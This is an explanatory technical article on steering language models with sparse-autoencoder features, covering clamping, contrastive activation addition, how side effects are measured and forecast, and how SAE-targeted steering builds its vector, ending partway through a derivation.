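# Feature-guided steering methods that correct for side effects

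## What does it mean to steer a feature, and what is a side effect?

Activation steering controls a language model while it writes by adding a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) to the model's internal state partway through the computation. For example, one vector might make the model write about weddings, and another about London. The method needs no retraining because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and it usually leaves the prompt unchanged too. An engineer can adjust the strength of the steering by multiplying the vector by a larger or smaller number before adding it.

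Steering rarely changes only the intended behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness or initiative, and had a separate model score the resulting text on 67 behaviours. Steering each behaviour significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 others.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a short list of features, many of which match something a person can name, such as weddings or the digits of a year. Each feature has a vector that engineers can use to steer the model, and they can check the full list of features to see what else changed. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) used this to build SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS) in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, and feature-guided activation addition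 (FGAA) followed in 2025. Both methods measure the unintended changes and use the measurements to construct a better vector. It is not yet settled whether that vector controls a model more specifically than turning up one feature does.

### The residual stream and its features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to predict the next token, then repeats the process with that token included. Anything an engineer adds to the stream at layer 12, for example, is therefore available to every later layer.

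Write h for the residual stream at one token after some chosen layer. The individual numbers in h have no particular meaning. An SAE redescribes h in terms that often do, and it works in two steps. The first step, the encoder, computes one number for each feature i:

z_i = σ(w_i · h + b_i)

Here w_i and b_i are learned weights, σ is a rule that turns most of the results into zero, and z_i is the feature's activation on this token. (Some authors call a feature a "latent".) The rule σ varies between SAEs. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Chalnev and colleagues used, each feature has its own threshold. A value below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it passes through unchanged (*Steering LLMs?*, by Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026, gives the formula). The SAEs in the Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) keep only the 50 or 100 largest values.

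The second step, the decoder, tries to rebuild h from whatever is left:

ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_F d_F

F is the number of features, b_dec is a constant, and d_i is the decoder vector of feature i, a direction in the same space as h. The rebuilt state ĥ never quite matches h, and the difference, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty on feature activity, so the network learns to rebuild h from few features at a time.

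Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which is few enough to inspect. The rebuilt state accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real one, leaving up to 35% in the error e, which no feature describes.

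After training an SAE, researchers infer what each feature means from the text on which it fires. For one feature that Templeton and colleagues found, the strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It also fired on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. A label like "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the text that activates the feature, which can differ from what happens when an engineer activates it by hand.

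### Adding, clamping and contrasting

The simplest intervention takes the decoder vector d of one feature, multiplies it by a number α, the steering scale, and adds it to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + αd

This is single-feature steering. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. The Qwen team describe a model that began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. They found a strongly active Chinese-language feature and suppressed it, and the Chinese disappeared.

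Clamping starts from the value the feature should end up with. The engineer picks a number c and sets the feature's activation to c, whatever it was before. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the operation as replacing one entry in the list of activations and leaving the rest alone. Templeton and colleagues' recipe splits h into its rebuilt part and its error, changes z to c in the rebuilt part, puts the error back untouched, and passes the sum to the next layer. They do this at every token. Since h = ĥ + e, and since the other features, the constant and the error are identical before and after, everything cancels except one term:

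h′ = h + (c − z)d

So a clamp is also an addition along d, but its size depends on how active the feature already was. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, write their basic update in the same form. Without putting the error back, the clamp would remove a sizeable part of the model's state at every token, even when c equals z and it should change nothing.

Suppose an engineer chooses the number 10, once as a clamp value and once as a steering scale.

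| Activation before | Clamping to 10 | Adding 10d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | adds 10d | adds 10d |
| 9 | adds 1d | adds 10d |
| 12 | subtracts 2d | adds 10d |

Plain addition and clamping are identical on tokens where the feature is inactive, which is most tokens of ordinary text because features are sparse. They differ once the text is on topic. When a model has started writing about weddings, the wedding feature activates without steering, and plain addition adds another 10d on top of that activation. Clamping instead raises the feature to a target value, or lowers it if it is already above the target. Golden Gate Claude, the public demonstration in which Anthropic's model kept bringing up the bridge, used clamping.

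Clamping a feature to 10 sets the size of the edit, but Che and Li point out that the encoder may not return 10 when given the edited state. The encoder measures the state along w, while the edit moves it along d, which is a different vector. For one feature in Gemma 2 2B, which fires on names the model doesn't know, they had to add about 3.5 times the requested change along the decoder vector to change the encoder's output by the right amount.

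Clamp values also tend to be far outside the feature's range in real text. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, and the model started to identify itself as the bridge. They report that interesting results typically required values beyond the observed range, and suspect this is because they changed only one feature, whereas several related features would be active together in natural text. Che and Li see the need for such values as a warning. Their unknown-name feature strongly increased the model's tendency to decline a question when they pushed it beyond its natural range, but had little effect within that range. Steering a feature can therefore change a behaviour even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that feature to produce it.

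Contrastive activation addition (CAA) needs no SAE at all. An earlier method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took a single pair of prompts, one about love and one about hate for instance, and used the difference between the model's internal states on the two as the steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Each pair is one multiple-choice question written out twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the residual stream at those two letters, and N pairs, the vector is

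v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

and steering adds αv at every token after the user's prompt. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to let people change the system) moved the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 without steering to 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = −1. A vector for sycophancy did almost nothing: 0.63 without steering, 0.60 and 0.56 with it.

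Chalnev and colleagues use a looser version as a baseline for SAE-TS. They take a set of texts that show the target and a set that don't, average the activations over all tokens in each set, and subtract the second average from the first. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) call this method "difference-in-means" in *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods.

Subtracting averages keeps every difference between the two sets of text, wanted or not. If the wedding examples are more cheerful than the others, the vector carries some cheerfulness. Panickssery and colleagues use pairs that differ in a single letter so that such extras cancel out, but nothing cancels them in looser sets of texts. As *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes, adding a CAA vector, like plain addition, also takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present, so the scale alone does not determine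 how the model will act.

### Why one push moves many features

Steering with one feature's decoder vector also disturbs other features, partly because of geometry. A 2,048-dimensional space has room for at most 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, but the Qwen team's SAEs for models with 2,048-dimensional states have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 features. Most of their decoder vectors must therefore overlap with others, at least slightly.

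The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. This works because only a few features are active at once, so the small overlaps between directions seldom add up to much interference. Templeton and colleagues rely on the hypothesis and call it useful, but say it has had little testing.

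Steering adds one direction at a size that ordinary text rarely produces. Adding αd_i changes the encoder's input for any other feature j by α(w_j · d_i). Two random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a steering scale of 100 shifts the input for a typical feature by about 2. A scale of 100 is not unusual, since Jørgensen and Hansen tried clamp values from 100 to 575 on a Gemma 2 model. The encoder's thresholds cancel many of these shifts, but features that were already active or just below their threshold do change. Real features also aren't random directions. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar decoder vectors tend to have related meanings, so steering should most affect features related in meaning to the target.

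Overlap is only one source of side effects. Later layers compute with the altered state, the model writes a different token, and that token becomes input for the next one. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder vector makes the model write the digits of years rather than write about months, which makes sense because a year usually comes next. The features that become more active in the steered text are mostly features for digits.

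Ong and colleagues found that similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects on behaviour, using the best of several similarity measures. One obstacle is that similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects can depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs, and no symmetric measure can predict both signs correctly.

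### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is any change that a steering intervention causes other than the intended one. This definition is broad, and researchers use three quite different methods to look for side effects.

The SAE can also detect off-target features, which are features whose activation changes even though nobody targeted them. These changes aren't always a problem. A model that writes about weddings will also activate features for brides and churches, and that is acceptable if the engineer wanted weddings. But activating features for the digits of years is a problem if the engineer wanted months. The SAE captures only the features it has learned, so it misses any changes that fall into the reconstruction error.

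Human readers or language models can judge whether steering has made the text less readable. Steering too strongly produces repetition and broken sentences. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature to around a hundred times its maximum activation, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers lowered the quality of open-ended answers, as judged by GPT-4 and by people, so they limited the range they used.

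Tests unrelated to the target show whether steering has changed the model's abilities or its behaviour elsewhere. A common one is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. Panickssery and colleagues found that CAA did not significantly change MMLU scores, while Anthropic, steering with SAE features, found that accuracy dropped markedly once the strength left a moderate range. Steering may also make a model refuse more often or change its social biases without lowering its exam scores.

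Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, sort side effects into language quality (readability), task capabilities, and safety and reliability. They measure the last two as the difference between the steered and unsteered model on the same prompts. Capabilities cover knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, while safety and reliability cover jailbreaks, refusals, bias and truthfulness. None of the three categories measures changes in features, so a method could score well with hundreds of off-target features, or badly with very few.

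Steering can change other behaviours even when the text stays readable. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues determined how strongly they could steer before the text degenerated, and they stayed within that limit. They still found 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour.

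## How are side effects measured in features, and can they be foreseen?

Running a steering vector through an SAE's encoder gives a misleading prediction of its side effects, as *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) showed. The vector has the same dimension as the residual stream, so the encoder can turn it into a list of features with almost no computing. Unwanted features on that list are the predicted side effects.

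### Why encoding the vector itself misleads

Mayne and colleagues built a CAA vector for corrigibility from 340 pairs of prompts and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 14 of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Feature 4888 was the most active, at 95.0. They then encoded a vector of zeros, which amounts to no steering. Feature 4888 was again the most active, at 89.1, and the two vectors shared four of their top five features.

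A feature can look strongly active in a CAA vector because of the constant b_i in the encoder's formula, z_i = σ(w_i · h + b_i). The model's states on real text share a large common component, whatever the text is about, and the SAE learns constants that offset it. For feature 4888, the common component makes w_i · h strongly negative and b_i is about 86, so the two roughly cancel on ordinary text. CAA subtracts one real state from another, which removes the common component but leaves b_i in the formula, so the feature looks strongly active. Scaling the vector up to the length of a real state doesn't help, because the component is still missing.

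Feature activations also can't go below zero, but a steering vector often pushes against a feature. Of the features that fired on corrigibility prompts with or without the behaviour, 51.2% fired more strongly on those without it. The encoder gives such features an activation of zero, as if they were irrelevant, and sometimes activates an unrelated feature instead. For example, feature 14004 fires on the prompts without the behaviour, while feature 3517, which points in nearly the opposite direction, rarely fires on either kind. The encoder represents the vector's push away from 14004 as activation of 3517.

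This helps explain why earlier researchers often found that steering vectors rebuilt from their SAE encodings no longer steered well. Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two real states separately and subtracting one set of feature activations from the other. The SAE then only handles the kind of input it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. Mayne and colleagues had not tested the idea, and it requires two encodings instead of one, either of which can introduce errors.

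Later work avoided the problem in other ways. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method that adjusts the list of features, while keeping it short, until the rebuilt vector performs well in the model. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, train a separate small SAE on differences between states, which they get by pairing each state from the wanted texts with the most similar state from the unwanted texts and subtracting. To name the resulting directions, they steer with each one and have a language model describe how the text changed. Their vector for unsafe answers contained components related to rejecting requests, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

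Even a perfect decomposition would only describe the push. It would leave out what the model does with it.

### Measuring the steered text

Chalnev and colleagues therefore measure the text that steering produces. They use "rollout" for each text the model generates from a prompt.

1. They add the steering vector to the residual stream at layer 12 while the model continues a short prompt such as "Last night", and collect many rollouts.
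2. They collect rollouts without steering.
3. They feed all the rollouts back through the model up to layer 12, now without steering, and encode the state at each token with the SAE.
4. They average each feature's activation over every token of the steered rollouts, and do the same for the unsteered ones.
5. They subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

In symbols, with f(x) for the list of feature activations at one token,

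y = E_steered[f(x)] − E_unsteered[f(x)]

The result y is the vector of feature effects, with one number per feature. The method encodes only real states and then subtracts the encodings, as in the remedy Mayne and colleagues proposed, so an effect can be negative.

The third step, reading the text back through the unsteered model, matters because the steering vector overlaps with many features. If the vector were still present when the SAE encoded the text, those overlaps would count as effects even if the model had written the same words. Without it, every measured change comes from the words. The measurement therefore includes the later layers' response to steering where it affected the text, but misses any change inside the model that did not.

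The method takes a lot of compute. Chalnev and colleagues generated 896 rollouts of 32 tokens for each of the SAE's 16,384 features, about 470 million tokens in total, and the model has to process them all again for the encoding. This is feasible because Gemma 2 2B is a small model.

The table gives the five largest effects of steering with each of three features.

| Steering with the month feature (12904) | Steering with the "say" feature (15874) | Steering with the wedding feature (4230) |
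|---|---|---|
| No clear pattern (6810): 4.58 | No clear pattern (6810): 1.57 | Wedding invitations and venues (13243): 2.42 |
| The number two (8641): 1.38 | No clear pattern (7507): 1.48 | Weddings and marriage (4230): 2.35 |
| Space before a number (8223): 1.31 | "Hello" (7972): 0.82 | No clear pattern (7507): 1.06 |
| Last digit of a year (8233): 0.98 | Start of a sentence giving a plan (16358): 0.65 | No clear pattern (14599): 0.86 |
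| Third digit of a year in the 2000s (10356): 0.98 | Existential reflection (3527): 0.55 | Marriage (2421): 0.74 |

Steering with the month feature's vector makes the model write the digits of years. Its ten largest effects are all on other features, eight of which concern numbers. Chalnev and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, but they found many other features whose effects similarly follow grammar or meaning. Steering with the "say" feature raises a feature for "Hello" and, at 0.48, one for the quotation mark that opens speech. In both cases the model writes what usually follows the text on which the feature fires. This fits the finding in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) that only some features have the effect on output that their labels suggest.

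Steering with the wedding feature raises the feature itself by 2.35, the second-largest increase after that of a feature for wedding invitations and venues. It also raises features for visiting family (0.71), female relatives (0.57) and famous couples (0.52). The measurement gives the size of each change, but a person still has to decide which changes are wanted.

Feature 6810 heads two of the three lists, but it is hard to interpret. It fires on 45% of tokens, and Chalnev and colleagues describe it in one place as having no clear pattern and in another as firing mostly on copyright licences. Features this common rise under many different steering vectors, so a high value is weak evidence about the effect of any particular vector. Chalnev and colleagues also fit a linear function that predicts the feature effects of any vector. Features 6810 and 7507 have some of the largest values in its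 constant term, the part that doesn't depend on the vector. The researchers suggest that some features may respond to incoherent text, which would make them rise whenever steering makes the output incoherent.

In one informal comparison, measured effects were also better than decoder vectors for grouping related features. Chalnev and colleagues started from the wedding feature in an SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B and repeatedly collected related features, using similarity of effects in one search and similarity of decoder vectors in the other. Both searches found the same five features. The search by effects found eleven more, including in-laws, newly-weds and photography, while the search by decoder vectors found only two more, parents and siblings. The researchers chose by eye which features belonged in the group, so the counts are rough.

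### Measuring a single step

A 32-token rollout mixes the immediate effect of steering with the effects of the words the model then writes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measures only the immediate effect. The model reads a 48-token passage from Wikipedia without generating any text, and Duan adds the feature's decoder vector at the last token with a steering scale of 1. Duan then records the changes in the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token, and in the features of a second SAE at a later layer. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Duan adds the vector at layer 12, and the second SAE is at layer 16.

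From these records Duan computes two numbers for each feature. Stability is how consistently the push changes the output from one passage to another. Write Δℓ_i for the change in the logits on passage i, and m for the average of these changes over n passages. Then

S = (1/n) Σ |cos(Δℓ_i, m)|

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A stability of 1 means that the push always moves the logits along the same line. (Duan also uses a signed version, without the absolute value, which penalises passages where the push has the opposite effect.)

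Collateral spread is how many other features move. Let C be the average number of later features whose activation changes by more than 0.05. A stronger effect on the output will usually come with more moving features, so Duan divides by E, the average length of Δℓ_i, with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero:

C̃ = C / (E + ε)

Duan measured 300 features in each of GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The passages for each feature include ones where it fires strongly, ones where it hardly fires and random ones. An effect counts as stable only if it holds across all three types of passage.

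Measuring side effects over a single step and over rollouts can give different results for the same feature. Steering that makes the token "the" slightly more likely could have little effect on the next step but send a rollout in a new direction. Steering could also change dozens of later features without changing a word of the output. The single-step measurement is better for judging how cleanly a vector enters the model's computation, while rollouts are closer to what a user would see.

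### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Duan mainly asks whether statistics that take little compute and are calculated before any steering can predict these numbers. The statistics cover the geometry of the decoder vectors, how often the feature fires, which other features fire alongside it, and its direct-logit footprint, which is how much the decoder vector would change the logits if it skipped the remaining layers. Duan fits a linear regression to some of the features and measures how well it ranks the others, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance.

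Without using the strength of a feature's activations, the regression predicted how features rank by the number of other features they disturb. Its predictions correlated with the measured ranking at 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama. For signed stability, the correlations were 0.55, 0.59, 0.40 and 0.45 in the same order. These predictions were better than those from firing frequency or activation strength alone, and they are accurate enough for picking candidate features but not for predicting what any single feature will do. The regression could not predict absolute stability in Gemma, where the correlation was 0.03.

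Duan offers an argument for why geometry should help at all. Treat the activation of a later feature j as a function φ_j(h) of the state h at the steering layer. For a small push, the change in that feature is approximately

Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h) · d

Feature j is most sensitive to changes in h along the gradient ∇φ_j(h), so steering with decoder vector d moves feature j if d overlaps with that direction. A decoder vector with many close neighbours is more likely to overlap with the sensitive directions of many later features, so more of them cross the 0.05 threshold. The feature overlap described in Section 1 works the same way, but within a single layer.

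The argument assumes that later layers are sensitive along the same directions that the SAE found earlier, which holds better in some models than in others. No single statistic predicted side effects well in every model. In GPT-2 small, the crowding of a feature's neighbourhood correlated at 0.47 with the number of features it disturbed. In Pythia, a regression on geometry alone reached only 0.09, and the direct-logit footprint was a better predictor, at 0.39. The footprint was also the better predictor in Llama, at 0.46.

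For a practical test, Duan took features that weren't used to fit the regression and ranked them by predicted cleanliness. Duan then steered the model on new passages with the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked groups, each containing 25 to 32 features. The figures below come from Duan's main selection rule for each model.

| Model | Stability, clean vs messy group | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy group |
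|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs 0.538 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 vs 0.803 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 small improved on both collateral and stability, and its collateral result isn't significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Llama's clean group disturbed about a quarter fewer features per unit of effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Chalnev and colleagues developed SAE-TS, the reduction was about 4%. When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs with ones four times as wide, changing nothing else, the statistics still predicted side effects, but the benefit of screening became less consistent and shifted from collateral to stability.

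An engineer who can run the model can also compute the gradient directly, with one backward pass per prompt. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested gradient predictions on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, with the probability of a correct answer as the outcome. The predictions closely matched the measured effects of small pushes. In cases where switching off a single feature changed the probability, the gradient predicted the sign of the change correctly 91 to 97% of the time, compared with only 17 to 35% for a linear regression of the probability on the feature's activation.

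Guo and colleagues also prove that activation data can't, in general, determine how a model will respond to a push. Ordinary text moves the model's state in only some directions, so two models could behave identically on all of it and still respond in opposite ways to a push in a direction the text never moves them. In an example they picked after the fact, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that ranked first on activation data made almost no difference, although the change to the model's state was four times larger than for the feature ranked 23rd. Switching off the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues did not measure changes in other features, but their proof covers any smooth function of the state, so it should apply to the smooth part of a feature's activation.

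These linear approximations all hold for small changes to a model's activations, but steering makes large ones. The London vector that Chalnev and colleagues built for Gemma 2 2B worked best at a scale of 100, while Duan used a scale of 1. Duan also tested scales between 0.5 and 2 in GPT-2 small, and the advantage in side effects had already faded at 2. The forecasts have therefore succeeded only at scales that would hardly change what a model writes.

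Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, forecast how large a scale a feature needs. They steered four models that follow instructions and define the required scale α* as the smallest one that raises the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points:

α*(f) = min { α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10 }

B(α, f) is the refusal rate when steering with feature f at scale α. The study tested eight scales and compared the required scale, α*, with how crowded the feature's neighbourhood was, measured as the average cosine similarity between its decoder vector and the 50 nearest ones. Crowded features tended to need smaller scales. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 2B, it was −0.29 at layer 20 and −0.51 at layer 22, but it disappeared at layer 24, where steering often made the text collapse. In Llama 3.1 8B it was about −0.2.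 In Qwen3 8B, crowding had no relation to the required scale among the features that responded.

An engineer could use these correlations to decide which features to try first, but would still have to search for the right strength, α*, because a regression on the same statistics explained almost none of its variation. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", which caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found. They expect a better classifier to strengthen the correlations.

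Their explanation for the pattern implies that the features that can be steered at the smallest scale could also be the least specific. In the 9B model, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Steering a feature with many close neighbours activates them too, and they also push towards refusal, so off-target features seem to contribute to the refusals. Duan's result for GPT-2 small also suggests this, but a smaller scale disturbs the model less, so the net effect is uncertain. Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for future work.

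Forecasting has gone further at the level of behaviour. Ong and colleagues use only unsteered text to learn a map of how a change at the steering layer affects activations four or five layers later. They apply this map to the steering vector, then use a linear classifier for each behaviour to predict whether that behaviour will increase or decrease. For the side effects they flagged as major, the predicted direction was correct in 68 to 78% of cases. How strongly a behaviour shifted depended mainly on the behaviour itself, and much less on which behaviour they were steering.

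### What an SAE leaves out

Every measurement in features depends on which features the SAE has. When Chalnev and colleagues moved to Gemma 2 9B, the 16,384-feature SAE had no feature that fired only on London, so they combined three others, for large cities including London, for cities in general and for the United Kingdom. With such an SAE, a vector that made the model write about London would look like one that made it write about cities. Some concepts are spread over several features, and rare ones may appear only in very large SAEs. In the survey's example, an engineer looking for an honesty feature may find none.

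An SAE's training data also limits which side effects it can detect. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a refusal feature, found using chat conversations, that failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. If steering changes how a model refuses, an SAE trained on web pages may have no good feature for detecting the change.

A side effect also appears only if the prompts elicit it. In Chalnev and colleagues' rollouts, a base model, trained only to continue text, continues an open-ended phrase. These rollouts include no requests for dangerous instructions or help with broken code, so a vector could make the model refuse more often or program worse without visibly changing the averages. For this reason, Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts, ranging from vague requests like "Book me a flight" to angry customers and borderline-harmful questions.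 Duan's panel of later features has a similar gap because it includes only features that fire frequently.

Averaging hides rare changes. Suppose steering makes the model write an insult in one of every 100 rollouts, and a feature for insults reaches 20 on that token. Over 100 rollouts of 32 tokens, the feature's average activation rises by 20/3,200, or about 0.006. The tenth-largest effect of the month feature is 0.63, about a hundred times as large. A developer would care about the insult, but the insult feature would be far down a list of effects ranked by size.

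Averages also hide changes that differ from one context to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using the same model and layer as Chalnev and colleagues but different SAEs. They removed a feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how the logits changed each time. For a given feature, the changes rarely shared a single direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually had effects along several directions. Features tied to an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had widely scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy changes each time. The average effect of a copying feature would describe almost none of its individual effects. Duan's stability scores of about 0.2 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the effects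 of adding a feature's vector are often just as inconsistent.

Steering strength can change the kind of effect as well as its size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in Qwen3 1.7B that fires when the model explains that it is an AI. On questions about its identity, the model gave such disclaimers 87.5% of the time without steering and never at a strength of 1,000. At 500 it often spoke like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Testing a single strength would have shown only one of these behaviours. The usual automatic checks for loops and very short answers found no degenerate text even in some settings where the variety of words had dropped to a third of normal.

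Features can also interact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder, whose decoder vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and car instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers kept their grammar but had placeholders where the ingredients or tools should have been, which measuring each feature's effect separately would not have predicted. A strict detector found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they steered in random directions that disturbed the model's state by the same amount.

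## How does SAE-targeted steering build its vector?

Rollouts show what a given vector does to the text, but an engineer usually knows which feature they want and needs a vector that produces it. Testing each candidate would take hundreds of rollouts, so Chalnev and colleagues measured a large set of vectors once and fitted a function that predicts the feature effects of any vector. They then used the function's weights to build steering vectors.

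### Fitting the effect approximator

They call the function the effect approximator, and it is linear:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector of length 1, and ŷ is the list of predicted feature effects, one for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. M is a table of weights with a row for each dimension of the residual stream (2,304 in Gemma 2 2B) and a column for each feature. The constant b has one number per feature. With M_j for the column that belongs to feature j, the predicted effect on that feature is

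ŷ_j = x · M_j + b_j

so the closer a vector points to M_j, the more it raises feature j.

Fitting M and b requires many vectors with known effects. Chalnev and colleagues used 50,000 decoder vectors from a second, larger SAE for the same layer, with about 65,000 features, because these directions cover a wide range of topics and patterns. They steered the model with each vector, collected rollouts and measured the effects on the smaller SAE's features.

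Each vector in the training data needed its own steering scale, because a scale that has almost no effect along one direction can ruin the model's output along another. SAE-targeted steering set each scale so that the model's loss rose by 0.5 above its value without steering. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.5 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls to about 61% of what it was. Every vector therefore damages the model's predictions by the same amount, though some do so at a much smaller scale than others.

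Every vector is rescaled to length 1 before the fit. The function doesn't take the scale as an input, so its prediction for x describes the effect of x at whatever scale raises the loss by 0.5. The function includes a constant, b, even though a vector of zeros would change nothing, because the training data contain only steered models, all with the same increase in loss. The constant captures the changes that appear when steering in most directions, whatever the vector is about.

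They chose M and b to minimise the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured effects. Because the squared errors add up feature by feature, this amounts to 16,384 separate regressions, each fitting 2,305 parameters to 50,000 examples. The paper evaluates the function by how well the resulting vectors steer, and does not report how accurately the function predicts the effects of vectors outside the training set.

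M_j and the decoder vector d_j are different directions for the same feature j. The SAE adds d_j when it rebuilds a state in which the feature is active. M_j is the direction that, over 50,000 trials, was associated with more of the feature in the model's text. For the month feature from the previous section, steering along d_j produces the digits of years. M_j should point more towards the training vectors that made the model write dates with months.

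### From the function to a steering vector

To target feature j, Chalnev and colleagues compute

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − λ · Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescale s to length 1. The bars denote the length of a vector, and λ sets the size of the second term. They used λ = 1 in every experiment. The engineer then picks a steering scale and adds s, as with any other steering vector.

The first term is the vector of length 1 with the largest predicted effect on feature j, because x · M_j is greatest when x and M_j point in the same direction. It does not account for effects on the other 16,383 features.

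The second term depends on all the features at once, but only through b. Mb is a single vector, the sum of the columns of M with the entries of b as weights:

Mb = b_1 M_1 + b_2 M_2 + … + b_F M_F

Steering along Mb changes the features in a pattern that resembles b, as closely as a single direction can, so subtracting Mb pushes against that pattern. The subtracted vector is the same for every target, whether weddings or London, so it can't correct a side effect specific to one target.

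### A case small enough to check by hand

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the SAE has two features, with M_1 = (3, 4), M_2 = (4, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the goal is to raise feature 1. M_1 has length 5, so the first term is (0.6, 0.8). Mb is 0 · M_1 + 1 · M_2 = (4, 0), which is (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Before rescaling, s = (0.6 − λ, 0.8). The table gives the predicted changes x · M_1 and x · M_2 for the rescaled vector, leaving out the constant b.

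| λ | Steering vector | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (M_1 alone) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | (−0.45, 0.89) | 2.24 | −1.79 |

M_1 alone also raises feature 2 because the two columns overlap. Subtracting with λ = 0.6 removes exactly that overlap and reduces the effect on feature 1, the target, by a fifth. Setting λ = 1 subtracts too much, so feature 2 falls by nearly as much as feature 1 rises, and feature 1 rises less than half as much as it does with M_1 alone.

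There is some reason to overshoot, because the constant adds 1 to feature 2 whatever the vector is. With the constant included, feature 2 ends at +1 for λ = 0.6 and at −0.79 for λ = 1. It would end at zero for λ of about 0.81.

The same arithmetic works in any number of dimensions. Let c be the cosine similarity between M_j and Mb, which is 0.6 in this example. Setting λ = c removes the overlap exactly. At λ = 1, the predicted effect on the target, as a share of the most that any vector of length 1 could achieve, is

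√((1 − c)/2)

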